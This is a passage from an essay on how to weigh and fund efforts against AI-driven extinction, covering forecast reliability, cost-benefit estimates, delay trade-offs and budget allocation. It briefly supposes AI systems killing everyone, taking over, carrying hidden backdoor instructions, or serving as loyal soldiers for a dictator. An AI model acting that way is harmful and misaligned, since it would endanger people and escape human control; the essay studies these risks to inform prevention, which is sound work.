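Independent arguments help, because they would all have to fail for a safety conclusion to be wrong. Physicists expect any tiny black holes made at the Large Hadron Collider to evaporate. If they are wrong, cosmic rays hitting dense stars should also create dangerous black holes, but astronomers can see that those stars still exist.

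Possible errors matter much less for larger estimates. An error term of 0.001 percentage points doubles a risk of 0.001% but raises a risk of 10% only to 10.001%. Allowing for error lowers estimates that are close to certainty.

Nobody could be confident enough in any safeguard to say that it keeps the risk of extinction at one in ten million per century, but such a future is still possible. The chance that an argument for lasting safety is wrong doesn't compound from one century to the next. If that chance is 90%, the remaining 10% still gives us a tenth of the long future's value in expectation.

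### Whether the numbers are fit for policy

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that governments should ignore estimates of extinction from AI because they rest on personal judgement and are "feelings dressed up as numbers". Astronomers can use thousands of small asteroid impacts and well-tested physics to estimate how often large ones happen, but AI forecasters have no similar past events to draw on and no theory that connects technical progress to a loss of control.

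A forecaster's record tells us little about whether their estimates of very small probabilities are accurate. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability, one of whom never gives an answer below 1%. Under a common scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the other would score better. A good record on elections and wars therefore can't show whether someone who says 1% for extinction should have said one in a million. Estimates of extinction risk from AI may also be too high because people who fear AI are more likely to study it.

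Hickman (2024), who works for the forecasting site Metaculus, however, thinks probabilities for unique or rare events can be useful for policy, as she argues in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*. Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, explains why it is hard to do without them. Before the *Challenger* space shuttle exploded in 1986, NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at 1 in 100,000 per flight, while its engineers put it nearer 1 in 100. There had been too few flights to show who was right, but NASA still had to decide whether to launch. The shuttles eventually flew 135 times, and two were lost with their crews, so the engineers' rough estimate was much closer.

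A decision to do nothing also implies that the probability is too low to justify acting. Suppose a safety test for new AI systems would cost Americans $1 billion and halve the chance that AI kills everyone in the country. American agencies value a life at $10 million, so the deaths of 330 million people would be a loss of $3.3 quadrillion, and the test is worth its cost if the chance is above about 1 in 1.65 million. If halting AI development would also halve the chance but cost $10 trillion, it is worth its cost only if the chance is above about 0.6%.

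These costs are invented, but they show when unreliable estimates matter. In the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster gave 0.38% for extinction from AI by 2100, and the median AI specialist gave 3%. At these costs, both groups should support the test but disagree about the halt. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that do good across a range of estimates, including very low ones. They also say that restricting AI would probably increase the danger. As one of their readers objected, that is also a confident claim about a risk they say nobody can estimate.

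Narayanan and Kapoor place the burden of proof on those who want to limit people's freedom, since a democratic government must be able to justify its rules to reasonable people who disagree. Price places it on those who would set the danger aside, because wrongly ignoring it would do far more harm than wrongly taking it seriously. Narayanan and Kapoor's principle is a persuasive objection to a halt, which would take a great deal from people on contested grounds, but a much weaker objection to a billion-dollar test.

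*Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* (2026) argues that more evidence won't settle the matter. If an optimist and a pessimist about AI both expect the years before a catastrophe to look normal, another normal year gives neither a reason to change their estimate. They may also interpret the same event in opposite ways. When an AI system finds many security flaws in software, the pessimist sees abilities growing faster than our control over them, and the optimist sees a warning that will lead to better laws. This is a real difficulty, but the two views don't predict exactly the same things. Many pessimists expected AI to have more trouble understanding what people want, and Hutchinson counted its success at this as a reason to worry less about extinction.

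### Forecasts of transformation and of steering

These objections are weaker against forecasts that AI will transform the world. Narayanan and Kapoor approve of forecasting AI milestones, because such events happen often enough to show who is good at predicting them. They warn that the milestones can be defined in ways that are too easy to meet. For example, forecasters on Metaculus gave a 96% chance that machines would match human intelligence before 2040, but the question defined this only by performance in graduate exams.

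Allowing for model error also lowers a high probability only slightly. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel put the chance of AGI before 2100 at 80%. If there is a 10% chance that the panel's reasoning is worthless, and the chance of AGI in that case is 40%, the overall probability falls only to 76%.

MacAskill's estimate of the chance that life from Earth ends for good is more sensitive to errors in the reasoning behind it, because it is so low. Assuming an average wait of 200 million years for a successor species, the chance that humans die out from causes other than AI and are never replaced came to about 0.02%. If there is a 10% chance that this reasoning about evolution is wrong, and a successor would in that case have only a 50% chance of appearing, the figure rises to 0.17%. That is eight times higher but still below MacAskill's 1%.

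The case for steering the future rests partly on precedent and partly on speculation. There have been many coups and dictatorships, so the forecast that someone will use AI to seize power has better precedents than the forecast of extinction. But no regime has lasted a million years, and no forecaster has a record of predicting which laws will still be doing good after that long. One of Thorstad's joke hypotheses is that a dictator named Carol will torture everyone for a very long time. Without the name, this is close to a danger that people who work on steering take seriously. They can defend this concern by explaining how loyal AI soldiers and copied minds might keep a dictator in power. A law on digital minds is harder to defend, because a critic can describe an equally plausible way for it to do harm.

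The optimizer's curse probably affects steering more as well. There are far more ways to influence a civilisation than to prevent its extinction, and estimates of their effects are less reliable, so the option that looks best is likely to owe more of its apparent value to error. MacAskill and Trammell's guesses imply that work on Flourishing is between 10 and 1,000 times better per dollar than work on Surviving. If someone starts by thinking the two are equally good, takes 100 as the middle of that range, and gives this guess the same 20% weight as the speculative threat in the table, the advantage shrinks to about 2.5 times. This is close to MacAskill and Trammell's own conclusion that Flourishing is at least comparable.

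A funder that wants to influence the shape of a transformed future can rely less on speculative probabilities by choosing projects with early results it can check. For example, it could fund a method for detecting secret instructions in AI systems and find out within a year whether outside testers can still hide instructions that the method misses.

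## Dividing effort, with and without astronomical stakes

The estimates that make preventing extinction look thousands of times better than improving global health count people who may live over the next billion years. Many people give those future lives little weight or don't trust the probabilities involved. They can still ask how much it is worth to prevent a catastrophe that would kill the eight billion people alive today.

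### Counting only people alive now

American agencies judge safety rules by what people will pay for small reductions in their own risk of dying. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to remove a 1 in 10,000 chance of death, together they would pay $10 million to save one life on average. Economists call this amount the value of a statistical life. At that rate, even a 0.1 percentage point cut in the chance that all Americans die is worth over $3 trillion.

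Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* applies this method to events that would kill at least five billion people. It combines Ord's estimates for AI, engineered pandemics and full-scale nuclear war into a 17% chance of such an event per century, or 1.85% in the next decade if the risk is constant. On these estimates, the average American has about a 1% chance of dying in such an event within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

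Shulman and Thornley then estimate the cost of a list of precautions, including better protective equipment, prototype vaccines, a network that tests wastewater for new pathogens, and research on AI safety. Together these would cost less than $400 billion over ten years. If they lowered the chance of a global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, they would save about 181,500 American lives on average. Valuing each life at only $7 million and discounting the benefit by 7% a year for ten years leaves $646 billion, of which about $517 billion goes to Americans who are already alive. With Shulman and Thornley's own best guess of a 0.5-point reduction, and more typical values for a life and the discount rate, the benefits are over twenty times the cost.

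Nobody has measured how much these precautions would reduce the risk, so the 0.1-point figure is a judgement. But the benefits to living Americans alone would cover the cost if the precautions removed about 4% of the risk that Shulman and Thornley estimate. If their estimate is ten times too high, the precautions would have to remove about 40% of the risk, which is much harder to believe.

Whether the spending is worthwhile also depends on what else the money could do. The table compares their figures with the two estimates Tarsney used for his donor, assuming that extinction would kill eight billion people.

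| Estimate | Cost per American life saved | Cost per life saved worldwide |
|---|---|---|
| Tarsney's cautious figures: $250 billion lowers extinction risk by 1 in 100,000 | $76 million | $3.1 million |
| Shulman and Thornley: $400 billion lowers catastrophe risk by 0.1 points | $2.2 million | $80,000 |
| The same, with a reduction of 0.5 points | $440,000 | $16,000 |
| Todd: $100 billion lowers extinction risk by 1 point | $30,000 | $1,250 |

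A government that will pay $10 million to save a citizen should fund everything below the first row. A donor who can save a child for $3,500 with vitamin A should choose only the last row, and even that row may overstate the benefit to people alive now, since some of the people saved might not be born yet. The best items on Shulman and Thornley's list would cost less per life than the average, so a few might still save lives for less than vitamin A does. The case for more government spending is therefore strong even if we count only people alive now, but on that basis it is doubtful that a donor who wants to save as many lives as possible should fund this work.

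Shulman and Thornley think longtermists should ask governments for roughly what this kind of analysis supports. A policy that gave full weight to all future generations could justify cutting pensions and medical care for a tiny reduction in risk, and voters would reject it. They argue that the more modest policy would reduce existential risk by almost as much. As an exception, they say governments should also fund projects that do little for people alive today, such as refuges from which survivors could rebuild civilisation, to the extent that citizens are willing to pay for them.

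This argument supports some kinds of steering more than others. People alive today have good reason to pay for protection against a dictator who uses AI to seize power, but much less reason to pay for fair rules about distant galaxies.

### What economists would spend on AI risk

During the Covid pandemic, Americans gave up about 4% of GDP to limit a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, asks what similar reasoning implies for AI. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year of American GDP per head.

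That is what people would pay to remove the whole risk, but spending might remove only part of it. In Jones's main case, AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone in ten years' time. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

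| Assumption that changes | Best yearly spending, as a share of GDP |
|---|---|
| None (the main case) | 15.8% |
| The risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Spending can remove at most a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| Future people also count, as many as are alive today | 29.5% |

Jones also ran the model ten million times with randomly chosen assumptions, still ignoring future generations. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in about two thirds of the runs. One per cent of American GDP is about $280 billion a year, whereas *The Economics of p(doom)* cites an estimate that about $50 million was spent on reducing catastrophic risks from AI in 2020. Even if that had since grown a hundredfold, it would be less than 2% of $280 billion.

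In a third of the runs, however, the best amount was zero. It is also zero in the main case if the risk is 0.1% instead of 1%. The median superforecaster put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, which is about 0.05% per decade if spread evenly. Someone who accepts that forecast could therefore use Jones's model to argue for spending nothing.

I would be a mistake to conclude that today's small safety budgets are wasted, though.

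The model treats the first dollar as only about 1.4 times as effective as the average dollar in a full year's GDP, but in reality the first few projects in a new field may do far more good than the average.

In slides, Jones (2025) considers whether to build such AI at all if it would raise economic growth to 10% a year but might kill everyone. The answer depends on how much people gain from becoming richer. If every doubling of income adds the same amount to well-being, they should accept a risk of up to 33%. If extra income soon stops mattering much, the limit falls to 2% or less. But if AI also halves death rates, even people who care little about extra income should accept a risk of about 25%, because they might otherwise die of cancer or heart disease.

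*The Economics of p(doom)* finds an even larger gap. It assumes that AI raises growth to 30% a year and that people discount the future by 3% a year. The highest acceptable risk of immediate extinction is 45% if every doubling of income is equally valuable, but about 1 in 100,000 under a more cautious assumption about the value of income.

The second figure is so low partly because of how the model measures income. Its results imply that people now consume about 47,000 times the amount at which life would be worth nothing. Under the cautious assumption, they already have 99.998% of the maximum well-being that consumption could bring, so growth can add almost nothing. If that multiple were only 10 instead of 47,000, the acceptable risk would be about 5%. The model also leaves out gains in life expectancy, which made a large difference in Jones's slides.

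Even if every doubling of income is equally valuable, *The Economics of p(doom)* finds that people should give up 87.5% of their consumption every year to avoid a 10% risk of immediate extinction. This sacrifice is smaller than it sounds because, with growth of 30% a year, the remaining 12.5% would exceed their present consumption after about eight years.

### The lives that delay costs

Bostrom's case for accepting a high risk of catastrophe starts from the 170,000 people who die every day. He assumes that the average person has 40 years left to live without superintelligence. If it brought everyone's death rate down to that of a healthy 20-year-old, the average would be about 1,400 years. Launching it immediately would then increase life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone, x, satisfies

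(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below about 97%. If success added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33%.

Very few people would accept a 97% chance of death for a 3% chance of living 1,400 years. Bostrom himself notes that few would bet their lives on a coin flip that could double the time they have left. His later models give less weight to extra years in an already long life, and to years in the distant future. In these models, the danger also falls as safety research advances. In many of them, the best plan is to develop the technology quickly and then pause for a few months or years before using it widely, because researchers can learn the most about its safety once they have the actual system. He warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

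A simpler calculation shows when a one-year delay helps people alive today. About 0.75% of them will die during that year. If AI could have saved all of those people, but has a chance x of killing everyone, the delay lowers the average chance of survival by about 0.75% × (1 − x). The delay helps only if it also reduces x by more than that.

| Chance that AI kills everyone if launched now | Reduction that makes a year's delay worthwhile |
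|---|---|
| 1% | 0.74 percentage points |
| 10% | 0.68 points |
| 50% | 0.38 points |

Suppose we count only people alive today. If the risk is 1%, a year of research would have to remove about three quarters of it to justify a year's delay. If the risk is 50% and each year of research lowers it by one percentage point, as in the earlier example, waiting a year is clearly worthwhile. So the interests of people alive today can favour either speed or delay, depending on how dangerous AI is and how quickly research makes it safer.

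In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom objects that Bostrom leaves out future generations and most of what living people want beyond their own well-being. Parents, for example, may care more about their children's world than about living to 1,000. Haggstrom also thinks nobody should take such a gamble without the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's people. Bostrom has replied to similar criticism that he wouldn't endorse considering only existing people as his overall view. He said it might be part of a more plausible view, or one group in a "moral parliament", where several moral theories share the decision.

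Haggstrom's point about consent is strong whatever the numbers are, because old or seriously ill people have much more to gain from speed than healthy young people do, and an average can hide that conflict.

Including future generations usually strengthens the case for delay, but *The standard case for delaying AI appears to rest on non-utilitarian assumptions* questions whether it always does. If an AI civilisation would be as good as a human one, someone who cares only about total well-being can't count its arrival as an enormous loss. The case for delay then depends much more on the people who would die in a takeover.

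### Splitting a budget

Suppose a foundation provides nearly all the money for two causes, preventing extinction and steering a transformed world. It thinks doubling the spending on the first would do 70 units of good and doubling the spending on the second would do 30, however much each already receives. Returns are then logarithmic, so if the foundation spends x on the first cause and y on the second, the next dollar does good in proportion to 70/x in the first and 30/y in the second. The budget does the most good when these are equal, so the foundation should spend 70% of it on preventing extinction and 30% on steering a transformed world.

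Small errors in the weights cause little loss. The foundation would lose as much by splitting the money evenly as by cutting its total budget by about 8% and dividing the rest correctly.

The best split depends on how quickly returns diminish. If they diminish more slowly, so that the good done grows with the square root of spending, the same 70 and 30 weights give a split of about 84 to 16. If every dollar does as much good as the last, all the money should go to the better cause. Some projects have increasing returns. A treaty may achieve nothing until the last nuclear power signs it, so half the necessary effort could produce much less than half the benefit.

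A small donor should usually consider what others already fund. Suppose the right overall split is 70% for preventing extinction and 30% for steering, but donors now give $90 million to preventing extinction and $10 million to steering. With logarithmic returns, the next dollar does almost four times as much good in steering. A new donor should therefore give everything to steering until steering has received about $29 million more. So someone can think that preventing extinction deserves most of the world's effort and still give all their own money to steering.

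This also affects how to read the survey MacAskill ran at the Existential Security Summit in February 2026. He asked where respondents would place one highly capable person who could work productively on any of nine problems. Concentration of power and power-seeking AI ranked highest, followed by a tie between the governance of a world with AGI and AI's effects on knowledge and decision-making. Biological risks were fifth, followed by the character of AI systems, the welfare and rights of AI, acausal trade (cooperation between agents that cannot affect each other) and space governance.

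The question was about one extra person, so the ranking doesn't show how the 16 respondents would divide effort across the whole field. If returns are logarithmic, someone could think AI safety deserves several times as much total effort as concentrated power and still send the next person to work on concentrated power, because AI safety already has so much more money and talent. The survey is therefore weak evidence of even this small group's priorities, and it doesn't show that its members think extinction matters less than dictatorship.

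A foundation that divides its money by cause assumes that it can compare all the benefits on one scale. If it can't, it may give separate budgets to rival worldviews, such as one that counts only living people and one that counts all future generations. This prevents all the money from going to one worldview just because the numbers are larger under it. But it can waste money if the people managing the budgets never cooperate.

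| Good done by $1 million, as judged by each view | Malaria nets | Pandemic vaccines | Refuges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting only living people | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| Counting all future generations | 0 | 8 | 10 |

If the supporters of each view have $10 million and fund their own favourite, each group achieves 100 units by its own standard. If both groups fund vaccines, each achieves 160. The numbers are invented, but they show why people with rival views should look for a shared second choice before spending separately.

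*Cause Prioritization & Global Catastrophic Risk* (Clatterbuck, 2024) describes work at the research organisation Rethink Priorities on how such comparisons change with different assumptions. In one study there, Laura Duffy counted only effects over the next 120 to 180 years. Projects that lowered existential risk by less than 0.015 percentage points per billion dollars did about as much good as malaria nets. More effective projects did 10 to 50 times as much, and even very favourable assumptions raised this to only about a hundred times. Under the organisation's estimates of animals' capacity for well-being, campaigns to free hens from cages did at least as well as reducing existential risk in every plausible scenario.

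The possibility of making things worse mattered a lot. In one of Duffy's scenarios, a project has a 20% chance of affecting existential risk and, if it does, a 55% chance of lowering it. Funding it therefore has an 11% chance of lowering the risk, a 9% chance of raising it and an 80% chance of changing nothing.

Rethink Priorities also tried risk-averse decision rules, and Clatterbuck reports that some favoured existential risk work while others favoured causes such as global health. This makes sense, because people can be averse to different things. A donor who most wants to avoid the worst futures will give extra weight to preventing extinction, while one who most wants to avoid wasting their own money will dislike the 80% chance of changing nothing and may prefer malaria nets. So caution alone doesn't give a donor a reason to choose either.

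### Whether talk of extinction crowds out present harms

Public attention is limited too, and some critics think warnings about extinction take too much of it. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, argue that AI already harms people, worsens inequality and threatens freedom, so these problems should come first. They also suspect that warnings about rogue AI help the industry's leaders, who could use new rules to strengthen their position. They propose instead building institutions that reduce present harms and prepare society for new ones.

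Experiments give little support to the claim about attention. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested it in three online experiments, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. According to DIZH, a digitalisation programme run by Zurich's universities, more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain took part. Participants remained very concerned about current problems even after reading dramatic warnings.

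This is good evidence that one kind of worry doesn't automatically push out another among ordinary readers. It is weaker evidence about a parliament that has time for only one AI bill this year, or a foundation with a fixed budget. It also doesn't test whether companies benefit from the rules they propose. A law that required outside testing for discrimination, security flaws and dangerous abilities would avoid much of the conflict. A licence that only the largest companies could afford would support the critics' suspicion.

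### Projects that help in either kind of world

The pandemic measures on Shulman and Thornley's list are worthwhile even if a pandemic never threatens civilisation. Shulman and Thornley cite an estimate that Covid cost the United States $16 trillion. Lowering the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by 0.2 percentage points is therefore worth up to $32 billion a year, which is more than the measures would cost. Pandemics that bad have occurred roughly once a century, so the measures would have to prevent only about one in five of them to achieve that reduction. This argument relies on a kind of disaster that has already happened, so objections to speculative probabilities do little to weaken it.

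Better masks and early detection would also help in a transformed world, especially in the years when AI has made viruses easier to design but hasn't yet made defence much better. Keeping AI out of the command of nuclear weapons would reduce the danger of an accident if AI improves slowly, and of a machine starting a war if AI improves fast. Methods for finding hidden instructions in AI systems could expose a criminal's backdoor today and a plot to seize power later.

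A project that helps whether or not AI transforms the world isn't always the best choice. Suppose one project does 4 units of good in either case, and another does 12 units if AI transforms the world and none otherwise. The second does more good on average if the chance of transformation is above one in three. At the expert panel's 35% for 2040, the two are almost equal, so a funder who doubts that forecast has good reason to choose the first.
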